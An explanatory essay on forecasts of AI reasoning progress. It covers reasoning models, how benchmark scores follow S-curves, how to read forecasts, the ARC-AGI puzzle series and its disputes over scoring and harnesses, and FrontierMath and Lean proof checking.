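# How AI reasoning may develop over the next few years, and what forecasters expect

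## What is being forecast

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become much better in the past two years at problems that take many steps, such as writing a working program or proving a theorem. Forecasts of AI reasoning are estimates of how far that ability will rise, and by when. They differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The scenarios range from stagnation to faster progress than today's. To understand how informed people can disagree so widely, a reader needs to know what the systems do, how testers score them and what a forecaster means by a date.

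### Reasoning and knowledge

"Reasoning" here means solving a problem in several steps that depend on one another, without having memorised the solution. Knowledge is what the solver can simply recall, such as the capital of Mongolia. Working out which weekday 1 March falls on in a leap year that begins on a Tuesday takes a little knowledge (the lengths of January and February), but it also takes reasoning. The solver adds 31 and 29, divides the total of 60 by seven, and counts the remainder of four days on from Tuesday to reach Saturday, and a mistake in any step would make the answer wrong.

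If a puzzle and its solution were both in a system's training text, the system may have recalled the right answer rather than reasoned its way to it, and a tester can't tell which from the answer alone. This is why the makers of some tests, including the puzzle series ARC-AGI, keep problems private.

Problems with many dependent steps are hard because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. A solver who gets each step right 95% of the time, and never corrects a mistake, will finish a 20-step problem only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. A small gain in reliability can therefore greatly raise the chance of finishing a long problem, and so can a habit of checking one's work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reports a similar difficulty in practice. AI agents (systems that act on a computer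 over many steps) often had more trouble stringing actions together than with the skill or knowledge that a single step required.

### From language model to reasoning model

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. The program uses a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a weight. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each wrong prediction so that the next prediction is a little better. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage.

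A model fresh from pretraining can answer a hard question immediately, but it does only a fixed amount of calculation for each token. If it answers 347 × 28 directly, it has to produce the first digit almost at once. It does better if it first writes that 347 × 20 is 6,940, that 347 × 8 is 2,776, and that the sum is 9,716. Each line becomes part of the text it continues from, so it can use earlier results in later steps. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought.

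A reasoning model is a language model whose developer has trained it to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. This reasoning can run to many pages and include false starts, checks and changes of plan. Some current models always do this. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.2 in November with no way to turn the reasoning off. Users can still choose how much effort the model spends, and so how much test-time compute it uses, meaning the computation that goes into answering a question rather than into training. That choice can change how models rank. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that Fable 5.2 leads one well-known index at its maximum setting but ties with its rivals at 62 when set one level lower.

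Because the internet holds few examples of people writing down every thought, developers train models to reason well mostly by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, meaning tasks whose results anyone can mark right or wrong quickly and inexpensively. Examples include writing a program that comes with tests, or a proof in a form that software can verify. The model attempts a problem, usually many times, and a program or other grader scores the results. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the kind of working that led to a high score more likely, and the cycle repeats with another problem. No human has to demonstrate the right method, but marking has to be inexpensive because the cycle runs so many times. Choosing a promising research direction is not a checkable task, since the verdict may take years and people will still argue about it.

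There is decent evidence that these methods, more than pretraining, produced the recent gains. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) puts reasoning models at the core of capability improvements over the last two years. OpenAI is describing its own products there, but in November it also published its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that it did not train on. (A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if ten next tokens were equally likely.) Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although the models are almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3.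 The perplexity figures are limited evidence, because the test text was small and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement.

The method also affects where the gains appear. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in several measures of capability. The three measures that showed one were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. The institute warned that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

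### Why a steady cause gives an unsteady score

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of marking them. The score is usually the share of problems solved, and it depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness is the software that controls what information the model gets, what it can store and what it can do, such as whether it can run code, take notes or try again after a failure. The same model can get very different scores in two harnesses, so comparing two scores means little unless the harness was the same.

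Benchmarks also saturate, which means the best scores get so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates one system from another, and testers need a harder one. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, already has a section of "legacy" tests on its method page, *Intelligence Benchmarking* (2026). They include GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the original version of Humanity's Last Exam. Scores on replacement benchmarks start low. When *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of professional work in November, the best model scored 12%.

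As models improve, their scores on a benchmark tend to follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. This is because the problems vary in difficulty, and many are usually of medium difficulty. Weak models solve only a few easy problems. Once models can handle medium difficulty, they solve many more in a short time. After that, only the hardest problems are left, so scores rise slowly again.

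Epoch AI makes this precise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single number per model. Its formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and α says how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ, the logistic curve, turns any number into a share between 0 and 1: σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Run backwards, it turns a score p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, because success and failure are equally likely.

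Suppose a series of models starts with a score of 2% and gains 1.5 in log-odds every six months. (The numbers are invented.) Each gain multiplies the odds of success by about 4.5.

| Time | Log-odds | Odds of success | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −3.9 | 1 to 49 | 2% | |
| 6 months | −2.4 | 1 to 11 | 8% | 6 |
| 12 months | −0.9 | 1 to 2.4 | 29% | 21 |
| 18 months | 0.6 | 1.8 to 1 | 65% | 36 |
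| 24 months | 2.1 | 8.2 to 1 | 89% | 24 |

The underlying rate of improvement is the same throughout, but the scores can suggest otherwise. After six months, machines still fail the test more than nine times in ten, and an observer may well conclude that progress has hit a wall. A year later, newspapers report a breakthrough. Half a year after the table ends, the score would be 97%, a gain of 8 points, and someone would surely say that progress had stalled.

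Experienced forecasters get caught by this too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, went back over his own predictions and found them too slow, in part because he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as one from 10% to 20%. He had been treating it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. (In log-odds the first two steps are about 0.7 and 0.8, and the third is only 0.2.)

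Log-odds aren't necessarily the true scale of ability, though. Gregory Lewis argues against any such scale in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). On the logistic curve, the distance from 27% to 50% is one unit and the distance from 27% to 88% is three, but these distances depend on the choice of curve, and other curves can fit the data just as well. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but it can't establish how much better. So the S-curve is a good reason to distrust a sudden stall or leap in a single benchmark, but it gives little reason to believe that underlying progress is steady.

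### How to read a forecast

Forecasters rarely have one date in mind. They spread their belief over many years, and the figure in the headline is usually the median: the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A median of 2030 is therefore compatible with a serious chance of 2027 and a serious chance of 2045. The interval around it carries that information. Todd's forecast for the end of 2026, for instance, was that AI systems would have an 80% time horizon of six hours, with a range of roughly five to nine. (A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability.)

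Some published dates are modes, meaning the most likely date, rather than medians. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, described the course of events its authors thought most likely, and Todd notes that its date was earlier than their median. If a forecaster gives an event a 25% chance of coming in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% over later decades, the mode is 2027 and the median is the end of 2029, though both dates accurately summarize the same belief.

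People who talk about AI "timelines" may also mean different events. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), lists several, including the first system with some particular ability, a visible effect on the physical world, the moment when humans no longer take part in AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. These events could be years apart.

Forecasters who expect the same events can give different dates for "human-level AI" if they define it differently. Suppose Ruth and Omar both expect that a model will match specialists on any written exam with a marking key in 2027 and will be able to carry out a month-long project with no help in 2030. Both also expect that such models won't be doing most office work until 2036, because companies are slow to buy, test and reorganise. A journalist asks each of them when "human-level AI" will arrive. Ruth says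 2027 because she is thinking of the exams, and Omar says 2036 because he is thinking of office work. The journalist then reports a nine-year disagreement between experts, but asking "human-level at what?" would have shown that they agree.

Finally, some forecasts are conditional, meaning they apply only if something else holds. In November the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones) would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", as Mowshowitz quotes it. If governments or companies do cause such a slowdown and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecast will not have been tested. A reader who drops the condition also credits the forecasters with a political prediction they did not make, that no such slowdown will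 happen.

### Where systems stand in December 2026

The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all date from November. The best systems score close to full marks on mathematics problems with known answers, and they have begun to solve open problems. Results are more uneven on tasks that are harder to check. For its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents now complete 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Mowshowitz finds that OpenAI's latest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra,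 solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants.

Forecasters disagree about whether progress will slow, continue at the pace of the past two years, or accelerate. Progress would slow if the methods behind the recent gains can no longer be scaled up as quickly. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an early-2026 essay, expected this to happen in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation. Progress would accelerate if AI does more and more of the research that improves AI. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) added support for this view, estimating that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before. METR would not rule out anything from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, and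 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), answers that such extrapolations rest on tidy benchmark tasks, and that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the charts predict.

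## ARC-AGI and how its scores rose

ARC-AGI is a series of three puzzle benchmarks that measure how well a system solves unfamiliar kinds of problems. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first in 2019. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds new versions, tests the leading models on them and runs contests. Untrained people can solve the puzzles, but for years AI systems mostly could not. On version 3, the best official score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, or to 99.9% in a different harness. How much this rise should change a forecast depends on what the percentage measures and whether the models had been trained on similar puzzles.

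### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, formally defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a person or system acquires new skills, rather than the skill it already has. If Ada plays a new card game well after five hands and Ben reaches the same level after five hundred, most people would say that Ada is the quicker learner, and the definition builds on much the same intuition. With enough practice data, a developer can give a program almost any amount of skill at a single task. Some programs play Go better than any human, for example, but that is poor evidence that they would learn anything else quickly.

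The comparison between Ada and Ben is unfair if Ada already knew a similar game, so a test of learning has to control for what people and machines already know. ARC-AGI's puzzles rely only on "core knowledge", psychologists' term for the basic ideas humans have from very early in life. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on version 3, lists these ideas: objects persist, collide and can hide one another; shapes have symmetries, insides and outsides; things fall and keep moving; and some things act with a purpose. Version 3 contains no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things, and its designers are not even allowed to rely on green meaning "go".

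### A puzzle on a grid

In versions 1 and 2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the input into the output in every pair, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. Here is one pair from an invented puzzle, with B for blue, R for red and a dot for an empty cell:

```
Input                    Output
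. . . . . . . . .        . . . . . . . . .
. B B B . B B B .        . B B B . B B B .
. B . B . B . . .        . B R B . B . . .
. B B B . B B B .        . B B B . B B B .
. . . . . . . . .        . . . . . . . . .
```

One cell has turned red. From this pair alone, the rule could be "put red in the third row and third column", "fill the shape on the left" or "fill any shape that completely encloses a space". The third rule is possible because the shape on the right has a gap in its side. Suppose that in a second pair the closed shape is on the right, its hole is two cells wide, and both cells turn red. Only the last rule fits both pairs. The solver then gets a grid with several new shapes and has to draw the whole output.

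Most people would find ARC-AGI puzzles easy, and wide reading wouldn't help much in solving them. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a system can't recall the answer, and the handful of examples given is far too few for ordinary statistical learning.

Version 2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles take more steps to solve. In the invented puzzle, the colour of the filling might depend on the size of the hole, with a small key in the corner of the grid showing which colour goes with which size. The solver would have to recognise the key, measure each hole and then colour it. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a version 1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve a version 2 puzzle. The Foundation tested version 2 on more than 400 untrained people to make sure every puzzle was solvable.

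### A game without instructions

Version 3 consists of small turn-based games, which the Foundation calls environments. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win.

A game might open on a screen with a yellow square, a blue square, some grey walls and two white outlines. The agent presses a key, and the yellow square moves left while the blue one moves right. Another key brings them back towards each other, so the squares seem to mirror each other. The outlines are the same size as the squares, which suggests that the squares belong inside them. The agent moves the yellow square into an outline and nothing happens, but when both squares are inside outlines at the same time, the level ends.

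In the next level, both outlines are off to one side, where mirrored moves can't fill them together. The agent has to discover that a wall stops one square while the other keeps moving. A later level adds a tile that switches off the mirroring, and the level after that requires both the wall and the tile.

The solver of a grid puzzle has all of the evidence at the start, whereas an agent playing a game has to decide what evidence to collect, and every experiment uses a move.

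The Foundation made 135 of these games. It published 25 as a demonstration, uses 55 "semi-private" ones to produce official scores for commercial models, and keeps the other 55 for its contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, and the designers deliberately gave them different mechanics.

### What a score of 25% means

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes, compared with a human who is also playing for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a actions, then

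level score = (h/a)².

If the baseline for the mirror game's opening level is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Thinking doesn't lower the score, since only moves in the game count. The Foundation squares the ratio to penalise trial and error. In a preview contest in 2025, the winning entry was a small neural network that predicted which actions would change the picture and then tried many of them. It scored 12.58% on games its makers had not seen.

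Later levels carry more weight because they are harder and an agent is less likely to pass them by luck. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on up to 5. Suppose an AI matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on level 4 and never finishes level 5. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0)/15, or about 47%.

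An AI that beats the baseline on one level gets a little extra credit, which can make up for a slow level in the same game. The Foundation caps this credit so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the average. (The exact cap is unclear, because the paper's text gives the maximum level score as 115%, but its formula limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132%.) The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI completed.

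The human baseline has become easier for an AI to meet since the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the original baseline as the second-best of ten players. Under the revised paper of 20 April, the Foundation ranks everyone who completed a level by the number of actions they took and uses the middle person, or whichever of the middle two took more actions. The revision also changes the launch scores, raising Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.25% to 0.50% and moving it into first place ahead of the previous leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

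A typical person would not score 100%, though. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation accepted it if at least two of them finished every level, so "humans can solve 100% of the environments" means that some people could solve each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. A player who is somewhat slower than the baseline loses a lot from the squaring, and one who gives up gets nothing for the remaining levels. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, claims that humans reliably score over 90%, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's estimate.

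The score depends on how many actions an AI takes as well as which levels it finishes, so it is not the share of games solved. An AI could score 7.8% by finishing every level with about 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline, though Alberto treats that score as solving fewer than one game in ten. The same AI would score 11% at three times the baseline, 25% at twice, 44% at one and a half times, and 100% at the baseline itself. A large jump in the score may therefore come partly from an agent taking fewer actions in games it could already finish.

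### From years to months

The table gives milestones for each version. The Kaggle entries come from public contests on a website of that name. Contestants must use far less computation than a commercial developer can. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives their limit as $50 for 120 puzzles.

| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| | 2020 | Kaggle winner | about 20% |
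| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | 2024 | Best Kaggle entry | 53.5% |
| | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with more computation |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| 2 (March 2025) | 2025 | Kaggle winner | 24% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| 3 (March 2026) | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
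| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% in another harness |

The early Kaggle winners on version 1 wrote programs that searched through combinations of hand-written operations until they found one that fitted the examples. Language models took four years to get from 0% to 5%, even though they grew much larger in that time (Chollet, quoted in Willison, 2024). Then o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7% (Willison, 2024). The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that even the newest models still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026 if they answered without reasoning first, which is good evidence that the gain came from reasoning and not from extra knowledge.

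Version 1 lasted about five years before a system got close to 90%. Version 2 lasted at most 16 months. Version 3 lasted a little over five months if the 99.9% score counts, but if the 62.7% score is used instead, it hasn't quite been beaten yet. These three lifetimes aren't a clean measure of acceleration, since developers paid more attention to the series as it became famous.

The S-curve from the previous section also affects how the rise on version 3 looks. In percentage points, the step from 0.5% to 7.8% is the smallest of the three and the step from 30.2% to 62.7% is the largest. In log-odds the order reverses, with steps of about 2.8, 1.6 and 1.4, though log-odds are a rough guide here because the score isn't a simple share of problems solved. In July, many people still saw GPT-5.6 Sol's result as a failure. Alberto called it scandalously bad and scandalously good. He said that extending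 the line on the chart would put saturation at the end of the year, but saturation took about two months.

Newer models may have passed Astra's 62.7%. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, but the company's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, leads with professional and scientific work, where there is more room to improve. The 2026 Kaggle contest closed to entries on 2 November, and ARC Prize scheduled the results for 4 December. The contest's first round ended in June, and ARC Prize gave that round's top prize for version 3 to Tufa Labs, whose entry used a small open-source language model that played each game by writing and running Python code.

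### The dispute over the harness

At the launch of version 3, the Foundation gave models as little help as possible. It used the same short prompt to tell each model that it was playing a game and should win, and it provided no tools. The Foundation had already seen how much a tailored harness could distort the results. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the rest of the public set. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. In another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The researchers had evidently found a strategy that worked for some games but not others, and the model could not find one on its own.

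OpenAI argued on 29 July that the official harness had a large effect too. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but it had to interpret the game again on every turn. In the mirror game, an agent might work out that walls stop one square and then forget it by the next move unless it had written it down. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

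OpenAI turned on two settings. "Retained reasoning" lets the model see its earlier thinking, and "compaction" summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores aren't comparable because Opus 5's came from the harder semi-private games. Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set in the official harness.

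Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument. In his reply, which The Decoder quotes, he ruled out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that settings would then differ between companies, and thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

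By September, the Foundation was reporting scores from two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best scores as 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter.

Astra's 99.9% score with the Provider Adapter is probably the better estimate of what it can do in these games. As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter helps the model remember its own thoughts, which gives it no hint about a game's rules, and the human testers kept their memories too. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* makes the score sound more dubious than it is. It reports critics who attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation, and describes the adapter as a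 proprietary layer that rival developers can't use.

The 62.7% is the better figure for comparisons over time, because the earlier scores also come from a harness that discarded the models' reasoning. Even these scores may not be fully comparable. According to The Decoder, it is unresolved whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it did, some of the jump from Sol's 7.8% to Opus 5's 30.2% came from the interface. Discarding the reasoning may also explain part of the near-zero scores in the spring, in which case the models' ability rose less suddenly than their scores.

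### Better reasoning or more practice?

ARC Prize thinks the models became better at reasoning, and its recordings of their play support this. After GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize reviewed 160 of their attempts. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that correctly saw what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. Some dropped a correct hypothesis, and others got stuck on a wrong one.

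The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 played differently: it translated games into algebra and, without prompting, worked out equations for reflections. It solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level.

Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. It took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and Live Science puts the average reduction at 51.7% per level. An agent that was just trying things out would be very unlikely to need so few actions.

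The sceptical explanation is that developers trained their models on many similar puzzles. Because the puzzles are checkable tasks, a model can generate new ones in the benchmark's style, possibly millions, and the developer can train it on the reasoning that solves them. The hidden puzzles are then somewhat familiar to the model, even if nobody has leaked them. By Chollet's definition, a high score after so much practice is weaker evidence of intelligence, just as Ada's quick success would be if she had spent a year on similar card games.

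The Foundation believes that something like this happened with versions 1 and 2, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes reasoning written by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of digits, with no mention of ARC-AGI or of which colour each digit stood for, but it wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC-AGI's colour code. This strongly suggests that the model had seen a lot of ARC-AGI material in training, though it doesn't show how much this helped.

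The NVIDIA team that won the 2025 Kaggle contest openly trained a small model on artificial puzzles, then trained it further during the test itself. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team scored 24% on version 2, the top result among 1,455 teams. This shows that practice can get a small model some of the way on version 2, though large models later scored much higher.

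For version 3, the evidence of practice is indirect. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public, and could have rewarded exploration and rule-finding in similar games. Anthropic has not explained the gain. (The timing alone proves little, since the Foundation had released three preview games in July 2025, before several models that failed.)

The best independent check is Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, although it beat Anthropic's Fable models by about 10 points on ARC-AGI-3. It also improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a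 less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on the genre, but says Witness results aren't enough to determine what data Anthropic used.

A model that knows the rules before its first move must be drawing on something it learned earlier, so Witness supports the sceptics on that point. The other findings are weaker. Gains on two benchmarks are hard to compare because their scales differ, and ARC-AGI-3's squared score exaggerates improvements in efficiency. Opus 5 did worse than an older model in one game, but that may be chance. The results also come from one person's benchmark and concern Opus 5 rather than Astra, which scored much higher.

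Practice and better reasoning may both have contributed, and that explanation fits the evidence best. The designers of version 3 tried to stop a single strategy from working everywhere. They wrote programs that solved the games, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions. Astra still did almost perfectly on games it had never seen. If it had practised on similar games, what it learned was general enough to work with a wide range of new rules.

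It is less clear whether that ability extends beyond small games on a grid. Models that easily passed the earlier versions scored under 1% on version 3 at its release. The harness probably explains some of that failure, but the result is still a reason not to assume that success in one format carries over to the next.

### What ARC Prize concludes about AGI

The Foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. At the launch of Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on the model as the arrival of AGI. ARC Prize does not claim that it is AGI, though its president, Greg Kamradt, called the model a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalisation.

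This is consistent with the Foundation's statement, when it launched version 3, that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet said in the spring that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, which is a weaker claim than the one in the headline. A system that can't learn games that ordinary people pick up in a few minutes isn't AGI by the Foundation's definition, but one that can learn them may still lack other human abilities. The games' rules never change, chance plays no part, and each level has a fixed goal, whereas someone who starts a business or a research project has to cope with shifting circumstances and decide what is worth doing.

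ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. The first scores on such a benchmark will be especially useful if testers let the models keep their reasoning and developers have not had time to train on the format.

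## Mathematics, from exam problems to open problems

AI systems' scores have risen further in mathematics than in any other kind of reasoning. In the summer of 2025, the best model solved about one in twenty problems on the hardest tier of a leading benchmark. By September 2026, AI systems had solved every problem in that tier, and developers were announcing solutions to problems that no human had solved. Those problems have no answer key, so the evidence for a solution has to be a proof that someone can check.

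### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original, unpublished mathematics problems. Professional mathematicians write the problems, which are divided into four tiers of difficulty. Tier 4 problems are research-level and would take a specialist days or longer. Each problem has one definite answer, such as a number or a formula, which a program compares with the answer key. The answers have to be almost impossible to guess.

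A much easier problem shows the format. In how many ways can an ant take 20 steps along the edges of a cube and end at the corner where it started? The answer is 871,696,101, which nobody would guess by chance.

The marking program checks the answer but not the reasoning behind it. For walks of two, four and six steps, the counts are 3, 21 and 183. A solver may notice that these fit the formula (3ⁿ + 3)/4, put in n = 20 and get full marks without knowing why the pattern continues. A mathematician would have to prove the formula before publishing it.

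When Epoch launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. In June 2026, Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new version's 43 Tier 4 problems in September, then solved the last one that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

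The first and last scores come from different sets of problems, but the corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% overall would mean only about 9% on the rest. Todd, who does not separate the tiers, gives FrontierMath scores of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems and solutions, which is a better reason for caution than the corrections.

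Open problems largely avoid that worry, since no solution exists for a model to have seen. Todd says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. In 2025, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt said that GPT-5 had solved an open problem in algebraic geometry without human help, an early sign that the gap was small. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reports that the model used techniques from another area of the field, and that peer review was still pending.

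Epoch also tests models on open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of them. It fixes a budget of money and time and counts how many problems a model solves. This makes it possible to compare models and see how often they fail. Laboratories have no such limit when they attempt a famous problem, so their successes are evidence of what a model can do at its best but provide little information about how often it fails.

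### How a computer checks a proof

Most of the recent claims rely on Lean, a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel does the checking by applying fixed logical rules. In *Lean*, lecture notes from MIT, Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain that this suits AI because people have to trust the kernel but not the source of the proof.

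Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives a simple example. A number is odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k, so a proof that 3 is odd has to supply k and show that the equation holds. If the proof supplies k = 2, Lean calculates that 2 × 2 + 1 is not 3 and rejects it. If it supplies k = 1, Lean accepts it. A research-level proof may contain millions of such steps, but the kernel checks each one the same way.

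The kernel could have a bug, so programmers have written several kernels in different languages. A bug in one is unlikely to be in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

Even a perfect kernel would miss some mistakes. The noze company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three. A file may add its own axioms and so assume what it should prove. It may contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or a shortcut that hands part of the checking to other software. Or the formal statement may not mean what its author intended.

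Software can catch the first two. Comparator, a tool from Lean, takes a trusted file with the statement and a second file with the claimed proof. It checks that the proof establishes that statement using only a short list of permitted axioms.

Catching the third problem takes a human reader. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. A correct formal version would be "for every number N, there is a prime p larger than N such that p + 2 is also prime". If the person writing it forgets "larger than N", the statement follows immediately from the primes 3 and 5. Lean would accept that proof because it is valid, even though the statement it proves is trivial.

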